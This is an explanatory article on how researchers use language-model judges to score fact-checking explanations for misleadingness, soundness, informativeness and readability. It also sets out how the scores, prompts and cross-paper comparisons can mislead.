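# Scoring machine-written explanations with automatic judges: misleadingness, soundness, informativeness and readability

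## Why are machine-written explanations scored by another model?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to decide whether a public statement is true. Early systems returned only a label. Systems built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also write a paragraph or two to justify the label. These explanations need checking too, because readers can be persuaded to accept a wrong label by a fluent explanation or to doubt a correct one by a muddled explanation. Since 2024, a number of research groups have used a second language model, known as a judge, to do this. The judge assesses each explanation separately, scoring it from 1 to 5 on each of misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability.

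The reasons are mostly practical. The usual formulas for comparing two texts work badly on explanations. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another.

### The task and its data

Professional fact-checkers, such as those at the American websites Snopes and PolitiFact, publish a label and a written justification for each claim they investigate. Researchers treat that label as correct and call it the gold label. A fact-checking system receives the claim, sometimes with evidence from the web, and returns an explanation and a verdict, which is its prediction of the label.

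Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, built a fake news detection system called L-Defense. From a set of news reports, it picks the ten sentences that most favour "true" and the ten that most favour "false". A language model then writes one explanation of why the claim is true and another of why it is false. A smaller classifier uses the claim and both explanations to choose the verdict, and the user sees the explanation for that verdict, or both if the verdict is "half". Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, instead trained a model to produce the verdict and explanation from the claim alone, reasoning that retrieved text can introduce errors.

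Both groups tested their systems on two datasets from *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2022). RAWFC contains 2,012 claims from Snopes, labelled true, half or false. LIAR-RAW contains 12,590 claims from PolitiFact, labelled pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true or true. Yang and colleagues searched the web for each RAWFC claim's keywords and kept up to 30 reports per claim. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and anything published after the fact-check, so a system has to work with what was available before the fact-checkers published their verdict.

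The gold labels are coarser than the original fact-checking labels. Snopes uses more than three labels, and Yang and colleagues merged "mixture" and "unproven" into "half", so a claim that nobody has confirmed gets the same gold label as one that is partly right. When explanations are scored on LIAR-RAW, L-Defense and REFLEX both reduce its six labels to three, counting "barely-true" and "pants-fire" as false. Any score that compares an explanation with the gold label depends on how the labels were merged.

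### One false claim, two explanations

An example in the appendix of the L-Defense paper shows the kind of case a scoring method must handle. The claim is that the US Supreme Court ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. Snopes traced it to a blog post from 17 December 2019 whose headline announced a landmark decision that the post did not back up. The claim's gold label is "false".

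ChatGPT's explanation for "true" starts with Pelosi's opposition to Amy Coney Barrett, President Trump's nominee to the Court, whom Pelosi had called illegitimate at a news conference. It then moves to a disagreement between Pelosi and the Court, and from there to a ruling against her. It adds that Pelosi had not ruled out impeaching Trump again to delay the Senate's vote on the vacancy, and presents this as a sign that she worried about the Court's influence on impeachment. It ends by describing the conclusion as reasonable.

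The argument fails because a politician's disagreement with a nominee is not a court ruling, and the text mentions no case or date of judgment. The events are also from the wrong year, since Trump nominated Barrett in September 2020, nine months after the blog post. Yet the grammar is fine, the sentences follow on from one another, and the individual facts about Pelosi may all be right.

The explanation for "false" is that the sentences ChatGPT had received mention no such ruling. Those sentences covered Joe Biden's position on enlarging the Court, an upcoming hearing on Obamacare, and Pelosi's comment on a ruling that concerned the president's financial records, not impeachment. L-Defense correctly chose "false", but the explanation is thin because it leaves out the blog post and why anyone believed the story.

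### Three ways to score an explanation

Reference-based scoring compares a generated text with a model answer, in this case the fact-checker's own justification. The standard measure, ROUGE, counts shared words or word sequences. In its single-word version, ROUGE-1, the two basic quantities are

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

precision = shared words ÷ words in the generated text

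and researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference is "The court never ruled on impeachment". The sentence "The court ruled on impeachment" shares five words with it, so recall is 5/6, precision is 1 and F1 is about 0.91. The sentence "No such decision exists" shares none and scores 0. The false sentence gets nearly full marks and the correct one gets nothing.

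Such failures are less stark with real explanations, which are longer, but they still happen. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the first study of the task, compared two systems that explain a verdict by picking four sentences from a PolitiFact report. One was trained only to imitate PolitiFact's short justification, while the other was trained to predict the verdict at the same time. The first scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 (35.70 against 35.13), but human annotators preferred the second, giving it an average rank for overall quality of 1.90 against 2.03, where 1 is best.

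Those margins are small, and the human ranking covers only 40 claims, so we can't conclude much about the two systems. A more telling case in the paper is the claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The justification in the dataset mostly repeated the words of the politician who made the claim, and so did the sentences the imitator chose. The joint system got a lower ROUGE score because it included the figure a reader needs, which is that 699,924 trials were cancelled, slightly more than half.

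Yang and colleagues ran into the same conflict with their own system, CofCED. On LIAR-RAW its ROUGE-1 score was 17.14, against 23.08 for a version of the 2020 joint system, but their annotators ranked CofCED's explanations higher on every criterion. ROUGE, like any metric that compares text with a reference, also cannot score an explanation of a new rumour, because a reference exists only once a fact-checker has checked the claim. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024), which describes a method that needs no gold explanations, lists evaluation among the recent uses of language models.

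In pairwise comparison, which needs no reference, a rater sees two explanations of the same claim and picks the better one. If asked which of the two Pelosi texts is less misleading, most people would presumably choose the one for "false". Kong and colleagues used human raters in this way to compare explanations their model wrote before and after they adjusted its internal activations. The choice is easy to make, but it only ranks the explanations, so the preferred one may still be bad. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, and six systems make 15 pairs for every claim.

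Pointwise scoring rates each explanation alone on a fixed scale. A rater might give the Pelosi text for "true" a 5 for misleadingness and a 4 for readability without seeing the competing text. Researchers can average these scores over a dataset and compare systems whose explanations were never judged side by side. Kong and colleagues compared their own averages with those published for L-Defense in 2024, which is fair only if the judge and its prompt stayed the same.

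### What human ratings cost

People can also give pointwise scores, and did so before language models were used for this. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, asked people to rate explanations of why a tweet was or was not hateful. (Han Wang led this study, and Bo Wang led the one on L-Defense.) The study used 2,400 participants to cover 100 tweets, with three responses per item and up to 45 minutes allowed per survey. Even so, 69 of the 300 raters given the longest explanations did not scroll down to read them in full.

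Fact-checking studies have mostly been small. Atanasova et al. and Yang et al. each had three annotators rank explanations for 40 claims. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) also used only 40, citing the cost and time required by such a complex task.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Atanasova and colleagues, who mention 0.67 to 0.8 as the range that usually counts as meaningful, found 0.32 for overall quality and less for everything else. Yang and colleagues found between 0.31 and 0.43. Researchers check automatic judges against human ratings, which are themselves unreliable on this task.

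Using a model as a judge is appealing because it can score far more explanations than a small group of volunteers. The test sets of RAWFC and LIAR-RAW together contain 1,451 claims. Bo Wang and colleagues compared six sets of explanations, so covering every test claim would take about 8,700 texts and, with four qualities to rate, nearly 35,000 scores. Their ten human volunteers covered 30 claims. For the full comparison they used ChatGPT, citing earlier reports that it could rate text without a reference and came close to expert raters, and they checked its scores against the volunteers'.

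### Where the four criteria come from

Bo Wang and colleagues credit the judge's criteria to earlier human evaluations in the hate-speech study and the CofCED paper. The CofCED evaluation followed the one from 2020.

| Study | Criteria, with the wording in brief | How raters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Coverage (misses no important point); non-redundancy (nothing repeated or irrelevant); non-contradiction (nothing contrary to the claim and the fact-check); overall quality | People ranked three explanations, ties allowed |
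| Yang and colleagues | Informativeness (much evidence that helps detect fake news); readability (easy to understand); overall quality | People ranked three explanations from good to poor |
| Han Wang and colleagues | Fluency (proper grammar and structure); informativeness (new information, such as background and context); persuasiveness (seems convincing); soundness (seems valid and logical) | People scored each from 1 to 5 |
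| Bo Wang and colleagues | Misleadingness (consistency with the claim's real label); informativeness and soundness, worded as in the row above; readability (grammar, structure, sentences that fit together and are easy to follow) | ChatGPT scored each from 1 to 5; volunteers did the same for a sample |

An explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim, so it is unclear how annotators should have applied "non-contradiction" as Atanasova and colleagues defined it. That may be part of the reason agreement between annotators on this criterion was slightly worse than chance (alpha = −0.10). Later studies dropped the criterion.

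The meaning of "informativeness" has changed since 2020, when it was measured in a separate test without ratings. Annotators read an explanation and supplied the label themselves, so an explanation was informative if a reader could work out the verdict from it. Both annotators chose the correct true-or-false label 40% of the time when given PolitiFact's own justification, 30% with the joint system's explanations and 24% with the imitator's. Yang and colleagues made informativeness a ranking of explanations by how much useful evidence they contained. Han Wang and colleagues asked instead whether an explanation added background or context, and the judge was given this definition. An explanation can therefore score highly for material that has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

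Soundness keeps its definition from the hate-speech study, including the word "seems", so the judge, like the raters before it, reports how logical a text appears. Readability combines that study's definition of fluency with the CofCED paper's ease of understanding. Persuasiveness and coverage were dropped, and coverage had been the only criterion that considered what an explanation left out.

Misleadingness has no such precedent. Bo Wang and colleagues describe all four criteria as widely used in human evaluation, but neither of the two studies they cite had asked raters to score how misleading an explanation was. Han Wang and colleagues did study misleading explanations, by measuring how explanations changed readers' judgments. One group of participants rated how hateful each tweet was without an explanation, and others rated the same tweets after reading one. For tweets labelled non-hateful,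 the average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when participants read GPT-3's explanation of why the tweet was hateful. Across the study, explanations led raters to misclassify roughly a fifth of the tweets, measured against the labels from the group that saw none. Bo Wang and colleagues' 2024 criterion measures only whether an explanation is consistent with the gold label, not how it affects readers.

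## How does a pointwise judge turn an explanation into four numbers?

Bo Wang and colleagues introduced the four scores in 2024 and published the definitions but not the prompt. Kong and colleagues later printed a prompt in an appendix to the REFLEX paper and described it as consistent with the 2024 version.

### The prompt, filled in

The prompt first tells the model that it is a helpful, harmless and precise assistant. Then come the task, the four definitions, the format of the reply and three slots. Here it is in paraphrase, filled in for the Pelosi claim and ChatGPT's explanation for "true":

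| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Rate the quality of the explanation on four metrics |
| Misleadingness | Is the explanation consistent with the claim's real label? 1 = not misleading, 5 = very misleading |
| Informativeness | Does it give new information, such as background or further context? 1 = not informative, 5 = very informative |
| Soundness | Does it seem valid and logical? 1 = not sound, 5 = very sound |
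| Readability | Is the grammar and structure correct, and do the sentences fit together and read easily? 1 = poor, 5 = excellent |
| Reply | Four whole numbers from 1 to 5, in JSON |
| Claim | The US Supreme Court ruled against Nancy Pelosi on impeachment |
| Label | False |
| Prediction | Verdict: true. Explanation: Pelosi has called Amy Coney Barrett illegitimate, which shows that she and the Court disagree, and so on |

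JSON is a notation for names and values that other software can read directly.

The last slot in the printed template is ambiguous because its variable is named "verdict", but the task is to assess the explanation. REFLEX outputs its verdict and explanation as a single string, so the slot presumably holds both. The judge would then have both the predicted label and the gold label, and could score misleadingness just by comparing them. L-Defense picks its verdict with a separate classifier, so Bo Wang and colleagues may have given the judge only the explanation. Even then, the explanation often reveals the verdict. The one for the Pelosi claim, for example, begins with the statement that the claim is "reasoned as True".

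The text the judge scores as the explanation also depends on the system. When L-Defense predicts "half", the judge scores two explanations joined together, one for each side. For CofCED, it scores six sentences copied from news reports, with no argument connecting them.

### From one reply to an average

For the Pelosi text, a reply might be 5 for misleadingness, 3 for informativeness, 2 for soundness and 4 for readability (these numbers are invented). One call to the model produces all four scores.

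A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bo Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 when ChatGPT wrote explanations, so that ChatGPT could draw freely on the evidence and its own knowledge. For scoring, they set it to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time. The same explanation should then get the same or nearly the same scores on a second run.

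The published figure for a system is the mean over the test set:

system score = sum of the scores for all claims ÷ number of claims

On RAWFC's 200 test claims, L-Defense averaged 1.91 for misleadingness with ChatGPT and 1.95 with the smaller model LLaMA2. The difference of 0.04 amounts to eight points in total, which could come from eight explanations rated one point lower or from two rated 1 instead of 5.

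The mean also doesn't show how the scores are spread. A system averages 2 if every explanation gets a 2, but also if three quarters of them get a 1 and the rest get a 5. In the second case, one reader in four gets an explanation with the worst possible rating. Both papers report averages but not distributions.

### What the judge has to go on

The judge is given the correct label for each claim, and it probably needs it. When Bo Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for verdicts on the RAWFC claims without any evidence, its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) was 44.43 out of 100. A judge this weak at fact-checking could not reliably tell which explanations support the wrong verdict without the label.

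The drawback is that misleadingness scores, like ROUGE scores, are impossible for a new rumour, which has no gold label yet.

The other three definitions don't mention the label, but the judge also sees it when assigning those scores. It might give the Pelosi text a lower soundness score because the conclusion is wrong rather than because the argument is bad. Rescoring the same texts without the label would show how often this happens.

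The prompt has no field for evidence, so the judge cannot check the claim in the better of the two Pelosi explanations that the sentences ChatGPT had received mention no such ruling. It also cannot look up whether Pelosi really called Barrett illegitimate, and can rely only on what the judge model retained from training.

The judge gives no reasons for its scores either, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. In a case study, Kong and colleagues went beyond pointwise scores and had ChatGPT compare pairs of explanations and write a paragraph about each choice. One pair concerned the true claim that the actor Tom Hanks is related to the television host Fred Rogers. In its first comparison, ChatGPT praised REFLEX's account of the family tie as clear and accurate. But that account contradicts itself, since it describes Hanks's mother as a first cousin once removed of Rogers and then quotes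 her telling her son that Rogers is his great-great-uncle. Anyone who reads ChatGPT's paragraph next to the explanation can see that it missed the contradiction, which would not have been apparent from a score of 4 or 5 for soundness alone.

The model generates its reply from left to right, so it scores informativeness after misleadingness, and soundness after both, with the earlier scores already in its context. A harsh first score may lower the later ones, a bias known in essay marking as the halo effect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would reduce it.

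Making a separate call for each score would still be affordable. GPT-3.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens when Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested G-Defense, the successor to L-Defense, in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*. If a call takes about 650 input tokens and 40 output tokens, scoring the 8,700 explanations of a full comparison would cost between three and four dollars with one call per explanation, and less than fifteen dollars with four.

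Misleadingness is the only scale on which a high number is bad, and the prompt is badly worded on this point. The general instruction is that 1 is the poorest score and 5 the best "in addition to misleadingness". This must mean "except for misleadingness", which is the wording in the G-Defense paper. Taken literally, the older wording makes 5 the best score for misleadingness too, which contradicts the definition a few lines further down.

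A judge that followed the wrong line would give a 5 to an explanation that was not misleading at all. On RAWFC, each such error would add 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 to a system's average, so two errors would equal the gap between the two versions of L-Defense. Unless the judge gives reasons for its scores, readers can't tell these errors from severe ratings.

### Whole numbers and weighted scores

Whole-number scores lose information. Suppose the model is about to write a soundness score and assigns a probability of 0.1 to 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. At temperature 0 it writes 4. For a second explanation the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and it writes 4 again, although these probabilities average to a lower score.

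Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *G-Eval*, a method for scoring machine-written text such as summaries. It multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = Σ p(s) · s

Here s is each score from 1 to 5, and p(s) is its probability. The first explanation gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2, and the second gets 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8.

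Averaging over hundreds of claims does not always correct for the rounding. Suppose the judge gives every explanation from one system a probability of 0.55 for a score of 5 and 0.45 for a score of 4. The system's average is 5.00 with whole-number scoring and 4.55 with weighting. For a slightly worse system with the two probabilities swapped, the averages are 4.00 and 4.45. Whole-number scoring has turned a difference of a tenth of a point into a full point. Real explanations vary much more than this, so the distortion will usually be smaller, but it can go in either direction.

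Weighting requires the probability of each score, which GPT-4's interface did not provide when Liu and colleagues did their work. They instead drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score. For the first explanation above, 20 answers would contain about two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s. Their average would have a standard error of about 0.13, which is fine for comparing systems over a whole test set but imprecise for scoring a single explanation.

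G-Eval also scores one criterion per prompt, and weighting works best that way. If the model writes all four numbers in one reply, the probabilities for soundness depend on the numbers it has already written for misleadingness and informativeness. Weighting by those probabilities would average over the possible soundness scores but treat the first two numbers as certain.

### How later studies changed the protocol

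G-Defense splits a claim into smaller claims, works out which depend on which, and has GPT-3.5 write arguments for and against each one. The user gets a graph with a label and an explanation for every part, plus a short summary. One example in the paper is the claim that Congress passed the 22nd Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms, to prevent Franklin D. Roosevelt's re-election. The graph marks the amendment's passage as true and the alleged purpose as false, and the summary's verdict is "half".

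The judge is again GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, scoring all four criteria. Since GPT-3.5 handles only text, it must have received either a written version of the graph or only the summary. The paper's description of the automatic scoring doesn't specify which, though the human annotators had both the graph and the text. A written-out graph contains more separate pieces of information than a single paragraph, which may partly explain why G-Defense scored 4.60 for informativeness on RAWFC, compared with 4.17 for L-Defense with ChatGPT.

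Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Bing Wang led this study, and Bo Wang led both of the "Defense" papers.) Their method, LonsRex, trains small models to check a claim in steps, using rationales written by larger models. They cite the L-Defense paper for their evaluation but replace the judge with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, and leave out soundness. They still take the results as a sign that their models learned to build "logically sound verification chains", although they did not score soundness.

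| System | Judge | Text to be scored | Criteria | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Defense | "ChatGPT", version not given for the judge | One explanation, or two joined together for "half" | All four | True, half, false on RAWFC; six labels on LIAR-RAW, merged into three only to choose the explanation |
| REFLEX | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Apparently verdict and explanation together | All four | True, half, false |
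| G-Defense | GPT-3.5, version not given for the judge | Explanation graph or its summary, in words | All four | True, half, false on RAWFC; six labels on LIAR-RAW |
| LonsRex | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Step-by-step rationale | Misleadingness, informativeness, readability | Real, fake |

None of the four papers mentions probability weighting in describing its scoring. The judge in the LonsRex study was also one of the three models that wrote the training rationales, so it may have favoured text like its own.

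### Why scores from different papers do not compare

The REFLEX and G-Defense papers both use the 2024 setup of two datasets and four criteria, name GPT-3.5 as the judge, and report the L-Defense scores as a baseline. For misleadingness, REFLEX scores 1.79 on RAWFC and 1.77 on LIAR-RAW, while G-Defense scores 1.87 on RAWFC and 2.02 on LIAR-RAW. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that REFLEX's explanations mislead less.

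The first problem is that the baseline scores are old. In both papers, they match the 2024 scores to two decimal places for every system and criterion, which would be very unlikely if anyone had rerun the judge. Only the new systems got new scores, so readers could mistake a change in the judge or its prompt for progress.

The LIAR-RAW part of the REFLEX table also puts together averages over different sets of claims. Kong and colleagues removed the claims that came without evidence, which left 855 in the test set. L-Defense used the full test set of 1,251 claims, and G-Defense's token counts imply that it used about 1,250.

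The L-Defense paper shows how much the choice of claims can affect an average score. ChatGPT's explanations, written from the claim alone, averaged 1.97 for misleadingness over all 200 RAWFC test claims and 2.33 over the 30 claims drawn for the human volunteers. The system and the judge were the same, and the difference of 0.36 is larger than the gap between REFLEX and G-Defense on either dataset. But a sample of 30 is small, and removing a third of a large test set would normally shift the average much less.

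The accuracy and explanation scores that Kong and colleagues highlight for REFLEX on RAWFC come from different versions of the system. They tried four ways of adjusting their LLaMA-2 model, which gave misleadingness scores of 1.79, 1.91, 1.95 and 2.00, and the main table shows the 1.79. The version with the most accurate verdicts, whose macro-F1 of 64.99 is the paper's headline result on that dataset, scored 2.00 for misleadingness, which is worse than either version of L-Defense.

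Some differences in these tables are too small to interpret, even within one paper. Kong and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.0325 for the changes in misleadingness between versions of their system. This was larger than for any other criterion, so they added human comparisons. Given that standard error, G-Defense's advantage of 0.04 over the ChatGPT version of L-Defense on RAWFC is little more than noise.

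LonsRex's scores are even less comparable with L-Defense's. Its 4B model scored 2.13 for misleadingness on GossipCop++, a set of celebrity news stories, but this doesn't show that its explanations are more misleading than L-Defense's, which scored 1.91. GossipCop++ has only two labels, so every wrong verdict is the opposite of the right one, while on RAWFC a verdict can be half wrong. LonsRex also uses a different judge, and nobody has established that a 2 from that judge means the same as a 2 from GPT-3.5. LonsRex's score can only be meaningfully compared with others in the same table, such as the 2.02 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

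Researchers could avoid most of these problems by collecting all the systems' explanations and scoring them again with one judge, one prompt and one set of claims. They can no longer use the judge that Kong and colleagues name. "0613" denotes a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, which was shut down on 13 September 2024, according to OpenAI's list of retired models. Later versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the default in the G-Defense paper, are also called GPT-3.5 but are different models and may well score the same text differently.

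The date makes it unclear which model version produced the REFLEX scores. Some of the explanations Kong and colleagues scored came from Qwen-3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. By then OpenAI's own service no longer offered the version they name. They may have had access to it by another route, or a newer version may have done the scoring under a name carried over from the earlier paper. They do not explain which happened. This matters because, if a newer version did the scoring, the new rows and the L-Defense rows probably come from different judges.

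Alibaba has published the weights of the Qwen judge used for LonsRex, so anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run the same model years later. Repeating the scoring exactly would also require the full prompt and the settings.

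## Does the misleadingness score show whether an explanation misleads?

The judge tests for misleadingness by checking whether an explanation agrees with the gold label. This doesn't show whether the explanation supports the verdict it comes with, or whether readers end up with a false belief. The score seems weak even as a measure of agreement with the label. In some of the results Kong and colleagues published for REFLEX, explanations of wrong verdicts scored almost the same as explanations of right ones.

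### When the verdict and the explanation disagree

An explanation is faithful to the verdict if it gives reasons for the label the system chose. (Faithfulness to the evidence, or to the reasoning that produced the verdict, is a separate matter.) A verdict can be right or wrong, and the explanation may or may not support it, which makes four combinations:

| Verdict | Does the explanation support the verdict? | Is the explanation at odds with the gold label? | Example |
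|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | No | Pelosi: "false", because the sentences mention no such ruling |
| Right | No | Yes, if it points to another label | Health plan: "false", but the text half concedes the claim |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | iPhones: "false", for a claim that is partly true |
| Wrong | No | No, if it points to the gold label | Canadian border: "supported", but the text argues the opposite |

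The health plan example comes from the case studies in the REFLEX paper. The claim is that "pre-existing conditions are covered under my (health care) plan", and the gold label is "false". An early version of the model gave the right verdict and explained that the plan does not cover pre-existing conditions. It then added that the plan covers only conditions that existed before the customer bought it. Those are pre-existing conditions, so the second sentence supports the claim. A reader who pays more attention to the text than to the label could wrongly conclude that the plan covers them.

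One of the errors that Bo Wang and colleagues report for L-Defense concerns the claim that a Harvard study proved Apple slows down older iPhones on purpose to sell new ones. Snopes found that some software updates did slow down phones with worn batteries, though Apple said this was to prevent sudden shutdowns. The gold label is "half", but L-Defense's verdict was "false", and it explained that none of the sentences it had received supported the claim. This explanation misleads because it is faithful to a wrong verdict.

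In the border example, the claim is that Canada would like to reopen its border with the United States, and the gold label is "refuted". An early version of Kong and colleagues' model gave the verdict "supported", then explained that the "assistant" had wrongly labelled the claim as supported, since the border was closed and most Canadians wanted it to stay closed. ChatGPT compared this output with REFLEX's, which had the right verdict and cited the same facts. It called the early version's explanation more misleading and wrote that it "misrepresents the evidence", but the explanation was correct and only the verdict misrepresented the evidence.

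Someone who saw the word "supported" above that text would be confused, so ChatGPT's preference makes sense as a judgment of the whole output. But it also shows that a judge given both the verdict and the explanation can easily score the verdict and present that score as a rating of the explanation.

An explanation can also match the gold label when its content is wrong. Another L-Defense example uses the true claim that lions killed and ate a suspected poacher near Kruger National Park in February 2018. The explanation for "true" relies partly on a report of a man who was hunting illegally in the park when an elephant surprised him. That is hardly evidence that lions killed someone, but the explanation counts as not misleading under the judge's definition because it supports the right label.

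Kong and colleagues' stated aim is explanations that are faithful to the predicted verdict, and they treat misleadingness and soundness as the two scores that reflect this most directly. But comparing an explanation with the gold label measures that faithfulness only when the verdict is right. When the verdict is wrong, a faithful explanation should score worse than one that drifts towards the gold label. REFLEX's most accurate version was right on about 65% of the RAWFC claims, so for roughly a third of them a lower misleadingness score would suggest that the explanation is less faithful to the verdict.

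A simple way to separate the two would be to hide the verdict, have a reader or a second model guess the label from the explanation, and compare the guess with both the system's verdict and the gold label. A match with the verdict would indicate that the explanation is faithful, and a mismatch with the gold label would indicate that it misleads. The 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues had annotators guess labels this way but compared the guesses only with the gold label.

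Researchers can also ask people to rate explanations directly. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, had 103 journalists rate a system built on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system breaks a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, searches the web for answers, predicts a verdict, and writes an article and a summary to explain it. For five claims, the journalists rated how well the summary supported the system's verdict, and the average was 3.57 out of 5. A separate question measured how well the summary agreed factually with one by human fact-checkers, and the average was 3.39 after conversion to the same scale. The two averages are close, but using separate questions would show if a system did well on one and badly on the other.

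### Half-true claims

The table above oversimplifies claims with a gold label of "half", because the judge's prompt has no instruction for partial disagreement. A judge could reasonably give the iPhone explanation a 3, because Apple's motive was not what the claim alleged, or a 5, because the reader learns nothing about the part of the claim that is true.

The label "half" has more than one meaning. In RAWFC, it includes claims that Snopes called unproven, and the instructions that Kong and colleagues wrote for REFLEX define it as either partly true or uncertain for lack of knowledge. An explanation that the answer is unknown therefore fits the label even if fact-checkers found the claim partly true.

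The REFLEX case studies include a claim by President Obama that health care reform would cut the deficit by as much as $1 trillion over two decades. The gold label and REFLEX's verdict are both "half-true". According to REFLEX's explanation, the Congressional Budget Office had forecast a reduction of $143 billion over ten years and $1.7 trillion over twenty. If those figures are right, they fully support the claim. Only the explanation's closing sentence points to "half-true". It describes the statement as partially accurate but missing important details, without identifying them. ChatGPT nevertheless wrote that the figures supported the label and credited the explanation with "noting omitted details".

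A stock sentence like this is enough to make an explanation consistent with the label. An explanation can also largely fit the gold label when the verdict is wrong. One of the RAWFC claims is that the Obama administration was to blame for the shortage of N95 masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes found that the national stockpile had run down in 2009 and was never restocked, but that the Trump administration had also ignored warnings, so the gold label is "half". ChatGPT, which had received the claim and all the news reports, gave the verdict "false", one label away. Its explanation, however, was that the reports did not put the blame solely on Obama's administration and that the current administration had also failed to replenish the stockpile, which is close to what Snopes found.

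L-Defense's paired explanations for "half" verdicts match the label almost by design, even when both arguments are bad. The language model wrote each explanation without seeing the other, so the reader has to work out how much of each to accept.

Vague explanations may get better scores when the evidence can't settle a claim. Another of Kong and colleagues' case studies concerns the claim that 24 of every 100 children in American schools speak Spanish. The available evidence covered only the share of pupils learning English and the share of young Hispanics who use Spanish, so the gold label is "not enough evidence". Two versions of the model gave the verdict "refuted". One explained that the figure is less than 24 in 100, and the other said only that the statistic is wrong. ChatGPT judged the first explanation more misleading because it was more specific. That is partly reasonable, since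 a made-up comparison may be more persuasive than a bare denial. But both explanations lead to the same wrong label, and the vaguer one gives the reader less to check.

Altoe and colleagues cite a comparison of two major fact-checking organisations that found very low agreement on how accurate claims were, so they count a verdict as correct if it is at most one label away from the gold label. A misleadingness score has no such allowance. An explanation might score badly because it doesn't match PolitiFact's "half-true", when another organisation would have chosen "mostly true".

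### Discrepancy, a check that needs no judge

Bo Wang and colleagues proposed a second measure to see whether ChatGPT's misleadingness scores made sense. They called it discrepancy and described it as an objective version of misleadingness that ignores the quality of the explanation:

D = |score(verdict) − score(gold label)|

On RAWFC, "false" counts as 0, "half" as 2.5 and "true" as 5. On LIAR-RAW, the six labels run from 0 for "pants-fire" to 5 for "true" in steps of 1. For the iPhone claim, with a verdict of "false" and a gold label of "half", D = |0 − 2.5| = 2.5. For the Pelosi claim, L-Defense predicted "false", which matches the gold label, so D is 0. If it had predicted "true", D would have been |5 − 0| = 5.

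The calculation is easy to repeat, and good writing doesn't affect the result. But every explanation attached to the same verdict gets the same D, so the score can't be used to tell a good explanation from a bad one. For example, the health plan explanation gets a perfect 0 even though it half concedes the claim.

A less obvious problem is that discrepancy favors verdicts in the middle of the scale. On RAWFC, a verdict of "half" is never more than 2.5 away from the gold label. The test set has 66 false, 67 half and 67 true claims, so a program that always answered "half" would have an average D of 133 × 2.5 ÷ 200 = 1.66. That is better than ChatGPT's score with or without the news reports. On LIAR-RAW, always answering "half-true" gives 1.29, which is better than every system in the paper, including both versions of L-Defense. Both figures are calculated from the published label counts. A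 low discrepancy is therefore poor evidence that a system can judge the claims.

Bo Wang and colleagues argue that misleadingness and discrepancy follow similar trends, and that this partly validates the judge. Their averages are:

| System | D, RAWFC | Misleadingness, RAWFC | D, LIAR-RAW | Misleadingness, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CofCED | 1.53 | 2.74 | 1.33 | 3.64 |
| ChatGPT, claim and reports | 1.81 | 2.07 | 1.39 | 2.29 |
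| ChatGPT, claim only | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 2.27 |
| L-Defense with LLaMA2 | 1.30 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.20 |
| L-Defense with ChatGPT | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.31 | 2.06 |

Correlation measures "similar trends" on a scale from 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, through 0 for none, to −1 for a perfect inverse one. The paper doesn't give correlations, but they can be calculated from the table. Across all five systems, the correlation is about 0.15 on RAWFC and −0.28 on LIAR-RAW, so there is no clear common trend. Without CofCED, it is 0.85 on RAWFC and almost 1 on LIAR-RAW.

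With only four systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the RAWFC correlation does not. The LIAR-RAW correlation does, but the four discrepancies on that dataset differ by only 0.08. The case for the judge also depends on leaving out CofCED, the one system that doesn't fit, so it matters why it doesn't.

For the claim about N95 masks, the top three sentences that CofCED copied from news reports covered a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, the number of deaths in the United States, and Obama's advice to wash hands and not wear masks. CofCED's verdict was "false", but these sentences don't support any verdict. Bo Wang and colleagues conclude that CofCED scores badly for misleadingness, despite a respectable discrepancy score, because incoherent text is misleading.

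The judge may also mark down badly written text on every scale. CofCED's scores for readability and soundness on RAWFC were 2.46 and 1.93, while every other system got at least 4.4 for both. On LIAR-RAW, where its readability fell to 1.59, its misleadingness rose to 3.64, although its discrepancy was the second lowest of the five. A general penalty for bad style would produce this pattern, but so would giving middling scores to text that supports no label, which would be a fair reading of the definition.

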